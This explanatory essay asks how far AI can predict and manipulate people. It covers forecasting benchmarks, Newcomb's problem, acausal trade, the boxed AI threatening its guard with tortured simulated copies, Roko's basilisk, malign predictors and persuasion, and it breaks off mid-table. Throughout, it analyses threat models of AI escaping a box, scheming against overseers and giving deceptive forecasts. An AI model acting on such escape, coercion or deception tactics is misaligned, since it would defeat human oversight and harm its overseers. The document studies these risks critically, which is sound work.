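A comment on the LessWrong post *Security Mindset: Hacking Pinball High Scores* adds that a lot depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Suppose an AI has an escape plan that works one time in a hundred. If nobody notices the failures, 300 independent attempts give it a 95% chance of getting out. An equally intelligent AI that is shut down after its first failure has a 1% chance.

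By this test, the story of the boxed AI and the tone of voice still fails, because the AI can't correct anything after its one remark. The remark's initial effect is also far smaller than anyone's uncertainty about the people involved. If the AI could instead talk to the same person every day, learn how things were going and change its approach, chaos would be much less of an obstacle. But that scenario has a different remedy, because people could end the conversations.

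An AI that gradually earns money, gains users or takes over more of a company's decisions gets feedback all the time and can survive many mistakes. The third position is strongest for threats like this. Scheming is a mixed case, because the system may have months to study its overseers but may get only one chance when it acts against them. In the nanofactory plan, the AI can correct its design only if someone reports back from the laboratory. Even then it has to wait for the results, and a plan that takes only weeks may not leave time for many corrections.

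Acausal threats and bargains allow no feedback at all between the parties, so control can't make up for a bad prediction.

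## How well machines forecast human affairs

An AI's advantage from forecasting people better than they forecast each other depends on how much better than the best human forecasters it can be. On questions about politics and markets that resolve within months, machines roughly caught up with those forecasters in 2026. People still disagree about whether machines can do much better.

### Does intelligence help less with long plans?

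Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), argue that greater intelligence helps less as the forecast horizon gets longer. A sophisticated model of the economy may beat a rule of thumb by a wide margin over the next few months, but its errors grow over longer periods until it does no better than the rule. Extra skill therefore helps most at intermediate horizons, where forecasting is neither trivial nor hopeless.

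They also expect an AI with long-term goals to face humans who have AI tools for short-term work, such as writing software or designing a bridge. They imagine two firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. If intelligence helps least with long-term strategy, replacing the human chief executive with an AI brings little advantage.

Barak and Edelman's evidence includes the scores of Swedish men on the army's cognitive test, which has an average of about 5 and a standard deviation of about 2. Doctors average 7.4, while the heads of firms with at least 250 employees average 6.7 and earn three times as much. Members of parliament average 6.4. If fast information processing were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%.

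Heninger and Johnson don't accept the inference from people to AI, because people also do badly at many things that chaos doesn't seem to prevent. The Swedish scores cover a narrow range of human ability and can't show what happens far above it. Medical schools also select for exam results much more directly than company boards do. Among chief executives, the average score rises from 5.8 in firms with 10 to 24 employees to 6.7 in the group of largest firms, which would be odd if intelligence mattered less as decisions involved more people.

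The argument is strongest against what Barak and Edelman call "three-dimensional chess", meaning a plan that shows no measurable progress until the end and pays off only if followed that far. But an AI running a company could revise its plan every week instead of following one plan to the end. Chess itself, which they discuss in a footnote, also gives reason for caution, because teams of a human and a program used to beat programs alone, but the human now seems to be superfluous.

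In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala reviews human expertise and accepts that the limits on prediction are real, but still finds room for AI to improve substantially on people. Experts learn to recognise situations through practice, and practice only helps if they find out how well they did. Weather forecasters get quick feedback on the same task every day, and they perform well. The review lists intelligence analysts, parole officers and stockbrokers among the experts who perform badly. Their poor record might come from bad feedback, unpredictable subject matter or both, so it doesn't show that people have reached the limit of what can be predicted.

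### Are people already near the limit?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They argue that these events have a high "irreducible error" and that human performance is already close to it. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

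The usual measure of accuracy makes this claim more precise. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) defines the Brier score as the average of

(o − p)²,

where p is the probability you gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose you give ten candidates an 80% chance each, and eight of them win. Each winner adds 0.04 and each loser adds 0.64, so your score is

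(8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64)/10 = 0.16.

Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Your 0.16 may not look much better, but if each candidate really had an 80% chance, no other forecast could expect to beat it. In general, if the true chance is q, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (q − p)².

The first part is the irreducible error, and the second is the penalty for getting the odds wrong.

But the irreducible part depends on what you know. Suppose better polls showed that two-thirds of those candidates had a 95% chance and the rest had a 50% chance. The average chance would still be 80%, but the best expected score would fall from 0.16 to about 0.115.

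One critic wrote in 2026 that Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was already failing, because language models had overtaken the median member of the public and were closing in on superforecasters, who are generalists with exceptional forecasting records. That isn't enough to refute the prediction, which was that AI would not clearly beat trained humans. They should expect a tie if humans and AI are both at the limit of what can be forecast, but a tie would also occur for a while if AI were in the process of overtaking humans.

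### Machines against superforecasters

The best-known test is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't have been in the models' training data, as Epoch AI notes. Half of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. A program generates the other half from databases of things like share prices and armed conflicts.

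In the 2024 results that *Foresight Arena* (2026) cites, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 on ForecastBench (lower is better), while the public and the best language models both scored about 0.12. The Forecasting Research Institute later extrapolated that machines would match superforecasters in mid-2027. But in July 2026, about a year before that date, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models with a program that searches for recent news. The institute thinks its results fit parity better than machine superiority.

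Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute is comparing improving machines with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is fair. The institute acknowledges the same limitation and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

A less obvious problem is that the forecasters could see the market's price when they answered the market questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how much this helped. The scores below are for ForecastBench's own baseline models, converted from the benchmark's index back into adjusted Brier scores.

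| Forecast on market questions | Adjusted Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline models without the price | 0.235 |
| Baseline models with the price | 0.102 |
| The price itself, copied exactly | 0.085 |

These models did little better than a constant forecast of 50% when they weren't given the market price, and they were less accurate than the price itself when they were. Of 527 forecasters on the benchmark, 442 did significantly worse than the price. Cassi's system beat the price by 0.022 and the superforecasters beat it by 0.017, but neither lead is statistically significant after correcting for testing 527 forecasters at once.

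The superforecasters also saw the market prices, so the system's access to them doesn't make the comparison unfair, but it does make the result less informative about how much room for improvement remains. A system that starts from the market's judgment and adjusts it slightly will end up close to the best humans, even if it could never reach that level without the market.

### Professionals against bots

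The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having people and machines answer the same questions in the same season. In spring 2026, it compared ten professional forecasters with a team of ten leading bots on 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the scores since 2024. A negative score means the professionals did better.

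| Season | Bot team's average score | Clear win for the professionals? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

These scores are logarithmic. On a yes-or-no question, a lead of 20 points is like giving the eventual outcome a 61% chance when your opponent gave it 50%. A lead of 0.3 points is like giving it 50.15%.

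The bots improved greatly between mid-2025 and spring 2026, but the change since then is too small to distinguish from luck. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. Much of the bots' strength depends on choosing good ones, since a team of all 274 scored −12.1.

In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with a company that builds AI forecasters, says he thinks language models are now close to the best humans on social and political questions. A year earlier, he had written that they couldn't compete. He says their main advantage is how much research they can do. The company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question, and monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans to answer another. He says a model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week.

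This is closer to finding missing data than to having deep insight into people. It is still an advantage, and it suggests that some of the error people thought was irreducible came from not having time to read everything.

### Longer horizons and harder questions

Nearly all of this evidence is about events weeks or months away. A ten-year forecast takes ten years to test, and by then the machine that made it is obsolete. The recent results are therefore weak evidence about the long horizons where Barak and Edelman expect intelligence to help least.

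Researchers can check forecasts sooner by using a simulated world. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) tested 28 models on predicting quantities in one, including the size of a treasury, a population or a territory. More capable models tended to forecast more accurately at the shortest horizon (a rank correlation of 0.67 between capability and accuracy) but less accurately at the longest (−0.42).

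That result goes further than Barak and Edelman's argument predicts, although it seems to support them. If the distant future were unpredictable, strong and weak models should forecast it equally well. When the stronger ones do worse, they are probably making a correctable mistake. The result is also uncertain, because the 95% interval runs from −0.72 to −0.02.

In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), two models trained to forecast share prices scored lower on long horizons than on short ones, falling from 49.3 to 43.7 and from 56.4 to 52.3. GLM-5.3, a general model, scored higher on long horizons, rising from 48.9 to 57.4.

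An AI that is planning also needs conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if it took each of the actions it is considering. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, but that they did significantly worse on conditional ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to thought they were still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions. An AI could therefore be excellent at predicting who will win an election but much worse at predicting how a particular speech would affect the result.

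Alexander also writes that people and machines both forecast AI progress badly. In summer 2026, top forecasters of both kinds gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. That forecast alone has a Brier score of 0.9025. One surprise at 5% proves little, but he says forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Since they keep making the same error, at least some of it is presumably avoidable.

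### Individual lives

Predicting what will happen to one person is hard, even with a lot of data. Matthew Salganik and colleagues' *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American children and their families when the children were 15. The outcomes included school grades, eviction and a parent losing a job. The teams had nearly 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, collected from the children's birth to age nine.

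The best models reached an R² of only about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other outcomes. An R² of 0 means a model does no better than guessing the average. If grades typically differ from the average by 0.7 points, an R² of 0.2 reduces the typical error to about 0.63. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best models.

The result suggests that having a lot of data about a person isn't enough to predict their life. But it is weak evidence about the limits of prediction. A few thousand families is a small sample for machine learning, and a survey that stops at age nine can't record a teacher or an illness that changes a child's life at 13.

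Later work used far more data. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2024), Germans Savcisens and colleagues trained a transformer on records of jobs, income, addresses and health from Denmark, a country of about six million people. It beat earlier methods at predicting who would die within the next four years. This shows that richer records and a better model can improve predictions about individuals. It doesn't show how the Challenge would turn out with better data, because death isn't comparable with school grades. The model also only estimates the odds better, and can't foresee the course of anyone's life in detail.

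### What a plateau would show

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) accepts that there is a limit to how well social events can be predicted but says that nobody yet knows where it is. If machines' scores levelled off near those of the best humans, Narayanan and Kapoor's view would look more plausible. But the scores might also level off because machines read the same news as everyone else or rely on prices that people set.

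One good test would be to withhold the prices and check whether the machines still reached the same accuracy. Another would be to give them new information, such as private polls. If neither change made much difference, the limit on accuracy would more likely lie in the events themselves.

A continued rise in accuracy would show that people hadn't been near the limit, but not that near-perfect prediction was possible, because error scores can fall for years and still level off well above zero. Nor does getting the odds right on average show how accurate forecasts can become. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions in which crowds' probabilities generally matched how often things happened. But even if 80% of the candidates to whom a crowd gives an 80% chance do win, somebody who can tell the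 95% candidates from the 50% ones would still forecast better than the crowd.

### What a small lead is worth

A small lead in Brier scores can be worth a lot of money. On the day before the 2026 US midterm elections, superforecasters gave the Democrat Josh Turek a 52% chance of winning Iowa's Senate race, according to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). The prediction market Polymarket gave him 43%. If 52% was exactly right, the superforecasters' expected lead by the formula above was only (0.52 − 0.43)², or about 0.008. But a contract that cost 43 cents and paid a dollar if Turek won would then have been worth 52 cents on average, an expected profit of 21%.

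Turek won, but one race is little evidence of whose odds were right. Over 16 Senate races, the superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101, assuming the Democrat would win the undecided race in Alaska.

*Foresight Arena* estimates that even a good forecaster will lead a busy market by only about 0.01 to 0.03. You would have a lead of 0.01 if contracts cost 50 cents and you knew the real chance was 60%. If you staked a fifth of your current money on each of 100 independent contracts in turn and won 60, you would finish with about 7.5 times your starting money.

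In practice, fees would take some of the profit, and large purchases, by you or by rivals with similar AIs, would push the price towards the right odds. As in a long match, the edge pays only because you can afford to lose 40 of the bets.

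## Acausal reasoning and threats from simulated copies

A trader with a small edge needs many bets to get rich, but in Newcomb's problem, a predictor's much smaller edge over chance can be enough to decide a single choice, because one prize is so much larger than the other.

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. You face a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque one, and can take both or only the opaque one. Someone has already predicted your choice. They put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if they expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if they expected you to take both.

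### How good the predictor has to be

Evidential decision theory tells you to pick the act that you would be gladdest to learn you had picked. Suppose the predictor is right with probability a, whichever choice you make. Taking one box then gives you an expected

a × $1,000,000,

and taking both gives you

(1 − a) × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Taking only the opaque box has the higher expected payoff, conditional on the choice, when (2a − 1) × 1,000,000 > 1,000, where a is the predictor's accuracy. This means a > 0.5005, which an acquaintance could probably manage. The threshold depends on the prizes, and if the transparent box held $900,000, it would be 95%.

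Overall accuracy can mislead, though. Suppose 60% of people take one box and a predictor expects everyone to do so. That predictor is right 60% of the time, but the million is there whichever you choose, so even an evidential theorist should take both boxes. The evidential theorist's choice depends on how much more likely the million is if you take one box than if you take both. With the original prizes, a difference of more than a tenth of a percentage point favors taking one box.

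The difference also has to remain after you account for what you already know. If the predictor based its prediction only on your age, and you know your age, you learn nothing new from your choice about what is in the box.

Causal decision theorists take both boxes however accurate the predictor is. If x is the chance that the million is already in the box, taking one box is worth x × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more. Your choice can't change x, because the prediction has already been made. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the argument holds even if the prediction is certain to be right, since someone who takes one box and wins the million would still have done better by taking both.

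People who take one box reply that they are the ones who end up rich. Causal theorists answer that the problem rewards irrationality. They can also grant that, if you knew about the game in advance, it would be rational to become someone who takes one box. In a survey of professional philosophers published in 2014, about 30% favoured taking both boxes and 20% favoured taking one.

Some newer theories recommend taking one box for a different reason. According to the Alignment Forum's article *Newcomb's Problem*, these theories hold that you should decide as though you were choosing the output of your decision procedure. Both your act and the predictor's forecast depend on that output. All the theories assume the same accuracy for the predictor, so better prediction wouldn't settle the dispute between them.

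### Trading with someone you can never contact

In acausal trade, another agent with a similar choice takes the place of the predictor. Each side can help the other at some cost, but neither can send a message or check what the other did. Suppose helping costs you C, and the other side's help is worth B to you. If p is the chance that they help given that you do, and q is the chance that they help given that you don't, evidential reasoning tells you to help when

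(p − q) × B > C.

Newcomb's problem has the same form, with the million as B and the thousand as C.

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) adapts a case from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who can't communicate each receive a letter. Anyone who replies "C" (cooperate) gives $2 to each of the others, and anyone who replies "D" gets $5. If all the others cooperate, you receive 19 × $2 = $38. You should therefore cooperate if doing so raises the chance that each of the others cooperates by more than 5/38, about 13 percentage points.

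Suppose each of the others has a 60% chance of cooperating if you do and a 40% chance if you don't. Cooperating is worth 0.6 × $38 = $22.80 on average, and defecting is worth 0.4 × $38 + $5 = $20.20. If the chances were 55% and 45%, defecting would be worth $1.20 more than cooperating. A causal theorist would defect in both cases, because your reply doesn't change anyone else's.

The required difference shrinks as the group grows, falling to a quarter of a percentage point with 1,000 participants. Oesterheld wants to apply this to a universe, or many universes, with so many civilisations that a tiny correlation with each would be enough. In his example, if your cooperation makes each of a billion agents 1% more likely to cooperate, you can expect ten million more cooperators.

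This only helps if one act of cooperation benefits many people. If each participant could give $2 to only one stranger, chosen at random, you would receive no more on average from a billion participants than from twenty. Oesterheld answers that some agents care about what happens everywhere. If a distant civilisation reduces suffering, everyone who cares about suffering benefits, wherever they live, although they will never hear about it.

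### What could connect the two choices

The formula doesn't show why the other side's choice should depend on yours. The most familiar explanation is that each side runs a detailed simulation of the other. But if you simulate me to find out what I will do, and I decide by simulating you, your simulation of me has to contain a simulation of you, which contains another of me, and so on, so neither of us ever reaches an answer.

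A simple way to stop the regress is to have each program cooperate outright with a probability of, say, 10%, and otherwise simulate the other and copy its choice. The chain of simulations then ends after about ten levels on average, with a program that cooperates, and each program above it copies that choice. Two such programs always cooperate with each other, but each would also cooperate 10% of the time with an opponent that always defects.

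Programs can also cooperate without running each other. In a *program equilibrium*, each player submits a program that can read the other's source code. The simplest such program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program, because any change causes the opponent to defect. This cooperation is fragile, since even an extra space in one program's code causes defection.

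A more tolerant program searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. Two such programs will cooperate with each other if they search for long enough, even though each one's cooperation depends on proving the other's. To see why, let S be the statement that both cooperate. If S has a proof, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, and will therefore cooperate, so S will be true. The programs' own logic can prove that S is true if it is provable. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a logical system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. So S is provable, and both programs cooperate.

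*Acausal normalcy* (Critch, 2023) argues that civilisations would reach agreements in roughly this way, because writing out an argument takes much less computation than nested simulations. A reader who reviewed the post objects that searching for proofs is intractable, and that nobody knows how to extend the results far beyond simple programs in toy games. The objection seems right about today's AI systems, because it is much harder to prove what a neural network with an enormous number of parameters will do than to prove something about a program a few lines long.

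Oesterheld relies on similarity instead. If you and another person reason alike about strange problems, your decision is evidence about theirs, even if neither of you has a model of the other. The correlation is perfect with an exact copy in an identical situation. It weakens as the differences grow, but differences that don't affect the reasoning, such as the font of the letter, hardly matter. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) shows that two evidential reasoners can cooperate if each thinks they will probably reach the same decision, but that it would be foolish to cooperate with a causal theorist, who won't cooperate in return.

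Predicting the other side too accurately can prevent acausal cooperation. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who reads your postcard on its way to Hofstadter and tells you, with near-perfect accuracy, that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. You can then learn nothing more about their choices from your own, so you defect too. The others heard similar forecasts and did the same. The players would have done better if they had known less, or if they had all committed to cooperating before hearing the forecasts.

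People show some sign of this pattern. In experiments that Oesterheld cites, players faced a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player version of the letter game. They defected 97% of the time when they knew the other player had defected, 84% when they knew the other had cooperated, and 63% when they didn't know. That fits the idea that people treat their own choice as evidence of the other player's, but the usual explanation is that they are being irrational. When Hofstadter tried his game on 20 friends and colleagues, 14 defected. Oesterheld thinks correlations between people on Earth are usually too weak to matter.

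### Does chaos prevent acausal trade?

AI Impacts argues that chaos makes acausal trade harder, because you can trade only with agents whose relevant behaviour isn't chaotic. This is true of a deal that requires certainty, but the formula doesn't require it. In the letter game, suppose that chaos in the brain makes 80% of the other players choose as if by coin toss, while the remaining 20% reason exactly as you do. Then p is 20% + 40% = 60% and q is 40%, the numbers for which cooperating was the better choice. Chaos restricts you to deals in which the benefit is much larger than the cost, here at least five times as large.

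It also matters less for machines, because an AI on ordinary chips can make the same decision every time it runs if its designers want it to. A civilisation that leaves its trading to such AIs would be easier to predict than one that relies on brains.

Missing data is a bigger obstacle. To simulate a particular civilisation beyond the reach of any signal, you would have to deduce that it exists, what it wants and how it makes decisions. You could derive some of this in general terms from physics and evolution, but not arbitrary details such as a password.

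Critch therefore thinks that trades between particular pairs of civilisations matter less than norms that many civilisations would endorse. His main candidate is respect for boundaries, which means getting consent before crossing them, whether the boundary is skin, a fence, a firewall or a national border. He thinks moral philosophers have been doing something like this reasoning for a long time. AI Impacts agrees that norms can survive even if chaos rules out detailed models.

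Norms require much less prediction, but we have very little evidence about what distant civilisations endorse. The reviewer of Critch's post points out that most of them might hate logarithmic spirals for some reason we can't imagine. We might also already count as defectors because of how we treat animals. Without knowing which norms others follow, we can't estimate p − q, even if a small value would be enough.

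This uncertainty also limits how far the idea should change anyone's view of AI. Critch doesn't expect AIs to discover such norms and obey them automatically. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) suggests that vast gains would make it more important for AI systems to share the views on decision theory that people would reach after reflection. But the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of this research says the subject isn't currently one of the organisation's priorities.

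### Simulated hostages

The threat to torture copies of you comes from Stuart Armstrong's 2010 LessWrong post *The AI in a box boxes you*. A boxed AI tells its guard, Dave, that unless he lets it out, it will create several million conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years. Dave might not care about copies, but the AI adds that it will put them all in the situation he was in five minutes ago, and will torture only those who refuse to release it. It then asks how certain he is that he is outside the box.

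If there are N copies and Dave can't tell himself apart from any of them, it seems that his chance of being the original is

1/(N + 1).

With a million copies, that is about one in a million.

*Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), by the philosopher Adam Elga, had already defended this reasoning with a similar story. Dr. Evil is safe in a base on the moon and about to destroy the Earth when his enemies send him a message saying that they have made a duplicate of him in a replica of the base, and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should think it equally likely that he is the original or the duplicate, and should therefore surrender.

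To support the equal split, Elga describes a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin that lands heads 10% of the time, and also make a duplicate of him, whatever the result. Suppose that whoever wakes up learns only this: "either I am Al and the coin landed heads, or I am the duplicate and it landed tails." Elga thinks he should still give heads a 10% chance. If y is the probability he gave to being Al, then

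0.1y / (0.1y + 0.9(1 − y)) = 0.1,

which holds only when y = ½.

The controversial claim is that the probability of heads stays at 10%. Elga supports it with a variant in which the coin decides which of the two wakes up. Al knew beforehand that heads had a 10% chance, and Elga thinks that merely waking up tells him nothing about the coin. But by the same equation, anyone who thinks y is more than ½ should count waking up as evidence for heads, so Elga may be assuming what he wants to prove. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects more generally that such principles confuse uncertainty with risk, since having no idea which of two people you are is different from knowing that the odds are even.

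Dave's case also differs from Dr. Evil's because Dr. Evil's enemies never lie, while an AI can claim to have a million copies of Dave without making any. Suppose Dave thinks there is a 1% chance that the AI is telling the truth. Elga's principle divides only that 1% among Dave and the copies, so Dave should be about 99% sure that he is the original. Some philosophers would instead give extra weight to possibilities that contain more people in Dave's position. On that view, a 1% chance of a million copies makes it 99.99% likely that Dave is a copy, and the AI could make its threat more convincing by claiming to have more copies. That seems a good reason to distrust the view, at least as a guide to what Dave should do.

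This threat doesn't depend on acausal reasoning. If Dave is a copy, his refusal will cause his own torture, so a causal decision theorist has as much reason to worry as an evidential one. A selfish guard should probably give in if he believes the AI. A guard who cares about everyone else has to consider that the original will probably reason as he does, and that the AI gets out if the original gives in.

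Accurate prediction also protects a guard who is known to refuse. If the AI simulates Dave faithfully and sees him switch it off every time, it has no reason to make the threat. An AI that had already committed itself to threatening everyone might threaten him anyway. Nobody has a settled theory of whose commitment should win.

### What a copy has to get right

A simulated copy used as a hostage must be unable to tell that it is a copy, while one used to forecast the original's behavior must do what the original will do. Different limits make each requirement hard to meet.

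Chaos hardly weakens the threat to Dave. A copy's thoughts might drift from his within minutes, but neither of them can tell from the drift which one is the original. Chaos does make it harder to predict exactly what Dave will do, because if he is wavering, the copy may open the box when he wouldn't. The AI could still run a thousand copies and count how many open it, which would give a statistical prediction if the copies were good enough.

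Computation is a problem for both, though nobody knows how serious. AI Impacts reports that estimates of the computing power needed to run a human brain in real time range from 10^11 to 10^43 operations a second, depending mostly on how much detail the simulation needs. In an informal poll, most neuroscientists thought the answer was between 10^18 and 10^25. Suppose the AI has a data centre that performs 10^21 operations a second, roughly what a million leading AI chips could do.

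| Operations a second needed for one brain | Time to simulate one copy for five minutes | Time for a million copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^18 | 0.3 seconds | 3.5 days |
| 10^25 | 35 days | 95,000 years |
| 10^43 | 10^17 years | 10^23 years |

The last row is the estimate for simulating the random motion of molecules. An exact forecast might need that much detail if chaos amplifies molecular motion until it affects what Dave does. A hostage doesn't need that much detail, because its molecules can move differently from Dave's as long as its experience seems normal. It also doesn't need to run in real time, since a slow copy wouldn't notice.

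The hostage does need Dave's memories and state of mind, and a text conversation reveals very little of them. If he types 40 words a minute for an hour, he produces about 14,000 characters. English text carries roughly one bit per character once you allow for how predictable it is, so the AI receives less than two kilobytes of information. A human brain has something like 10^14 connections between neurons. Even at one bit per connection, Dave would need about 800,000 years to type that much information.

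This exaggerates the difficulty, because brains have a lot in common and an AI could fill in much of the rest from what it knows about people. But it couldn't fill in things that Dave remembers and never mentioned, such as the name of his first cat. It could give the copy a plausible memory instead, but then the copy would differ from Dave, and he could notice the difference if he knew what the copy remembered.

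Dave still doesn't know that he is outside the box, however, because the AI might invent a million guards with complete sets of false memories, each as sure as Dave that no AI could know about his cat. Elga's principle doesn't cover this case, because the invented guards' experiences differ from Dave's, and Elga's story assumes that technology can duplicate memories but not make them up. If Dave took the possibility seriously, he might still doubt where he was, but he would also have to doubt everything he thought he knew about the AI, including whether there was a real guard for it to threaten.

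A brain scan would be a much better source than a conversation, but scanning and emulating a brain is far harder. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have known how they are connected since 1986. In 2023, AI Impacts wrote that nobody had built a simulation that behaves like the worm, partly for lack of funding. Researchers published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, in 2024. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and as of 2026 nobody has mapped a whole one in that detail, let alone emulated it.

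A superintelligence might eventually solve these problems, but an AI that could scan Dave's brain would already have considerable access to the world outside its box. The original story works only if the AI can copy a mind but has no better way to escape than talking to the guard.

### Roko's basilisk

In 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might want to have existed sooner, and could therefore punish people who had known it might exist but hadn't helped to build it, perhaps by torturing copies of them. People who foresaw this punishment would help out of fear. Readers named the idea *Roko's basilisk*, after the mythical creature that kills anyone who sees it, because the threat is only supposed to work on people who have heard of it.

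According to one article titled *Roko's basilisk*, Roko meant this as an objection to Yudkowsky's ideas and used Yudkowsky's own decision theory to argue against his proposed goal for AI, which was to do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the topic from the site for several years, which made many people think he believed the threat. An encyclopedia entry, also titled *Roko's basilisk*, quotes him as saying that he never expected such an AI to torture people and that removing the post was "a huge mistake".

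The argument has a serious gap because once the AI exists, torturing people would waste resources and couldn't change whether they had helped. The Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* notes that agents using some decision theories can follow through on acausal threats anyway, but this would also require a lot of shared information and trust between the AI and the people it threatens.

The formula for acausal trade shows why. Punishing people is worthwhile for the AI only if their decision to help depends on whether it will really punish them, so they have to be able to predict the AI. They can't simulate a superintelligence, read its source code or prove anything about it, and they don't reason much like it. Their decision therefore doesn't depend on whether it turns out to be vengeful, so p − q is about zero, and the AI gains nothing by carrying out the threat. Making the AI more intelligent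 doesn't help, because the humans are the ones who can't predict. You could also imagine a different AI that punishes everyone who gave in to the first.

Yudkowsky's own reply is that rational agents ignore blackmail, which would make blackmailing them pointless. But blackmail is hard to define exactly. If an AI that enjoys torture offers to stop in exchange for something, accepting might leave both sides better off. If it started the torture to get something in return for stopping, a rational agent should refuse, but the two offers can look identical to the person who receives them.

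### Could beings in another universe corrupt a prediction?

In 2016, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable ideal method of prediction that weights every program by its length, might be *malign*, meaning that agents inside some of those programs could manipulate its predictions.

Some short programs describe universes with simple laws, and a few of those universes might contain intelligent beings. If these beings worked out that someone elsewhere was using Solomonoff induction to make important decisions, they could make some easily described part of their universe reproduce that person's data. Once the predictor gave high probability to the program describing their universe, they could change the output to make the person do what they wanted.

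The beings' program would need enough weight to compete with the honest one. An honest program has to specify the laws of our universe and which camera in that universe the data come from. The beings can work out which cameras matter, so their program doesn't have to contain that information. If this made their program 50 bits shorter overall than the honest one, it would start with about 10^15 times the weight. But nobody knows whether it would be shorter at all. It also has to specify where to read its output, and only some beings would bother to interfere.

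This argument depends on near-perfect prediction, because a single wrong bit eliminates a program. The beings would have to reproduce our data without error, presumably by simulating our universe within theirs. Solomonoff induction allows this because it does not penalize programs for long running times.

Every step of a real predictor's computation uses resources, and no physical machine could simulate a universe containing a civilisation to see what its inhabitants do. The literal version of the argument therefore fails for predictors with bounded computing resources.

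In a weaker version, a predictor reasons about such beings in general terms, much as Critch's civilisations reason about each other. It would have to guess what the beings wanted it to believe and give that guess enough weight to change a forecast. That seems odd behaviour for a well-designed predictor, though someone who designed it to consider every simple hypothesis might not have ruled this out.

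Another version of this threat does not require other universes. A machine that learns to predict might develop an internal process with its own goals, which makes accurate forecasts for as long as they build trust. Such a process would only need to recognise when a false forecast was worth the risk.

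## Persuading and manipulating people

An AI that wants Dave to open its box could try to talk him into it instead of threatening him with simulated copies.

In the strong form of the manipulation argument, the AI tests its messages on a model of Dave before sending them to him. The weak form doesn't need a model of Dave, since the AI might be somewhat better than humans at persuading people in general, or it might ask many people until one agrees.

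AI Impacts argues against the strong form. If chaos makes it impossible to emulate a brain, an AI can't test messages on an emulation. It should also be hard to find a strange image or string of words that reliably makes someone do something, because the person's exact response is unpredictable. AI Impacts suspects that the limit on persuasion is fairly low. It suggests checking how well the most capable human brainwashers do, but had not yet done so.

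Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence helps much with manipulation. They point out that being far cleverer than a dog or a child is little help when you want the dog's bone or the child's toy. But people do get bones away from dogs, usually by offering meat, though having the meat matters more than being clever. They only need to know that dogs like meat, and don't have to model the dog's brain. Human manipulators often rely on similarly simple knowledge. A fraudster who phones pensioners and pretends to be their bank only has to know that frightened people often act without checking.

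### Models of individual people

Nobody can emulate a human brain, but a language model can imitate people using what they have said about themselves. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI to interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then asked a language model to answer survey questions as each person would. They first reported that the simulations matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers when they took the survey again two weeks later. In a revised version of the study, they used Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, for most of the simulations.

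| Method of predicting a person's answers | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
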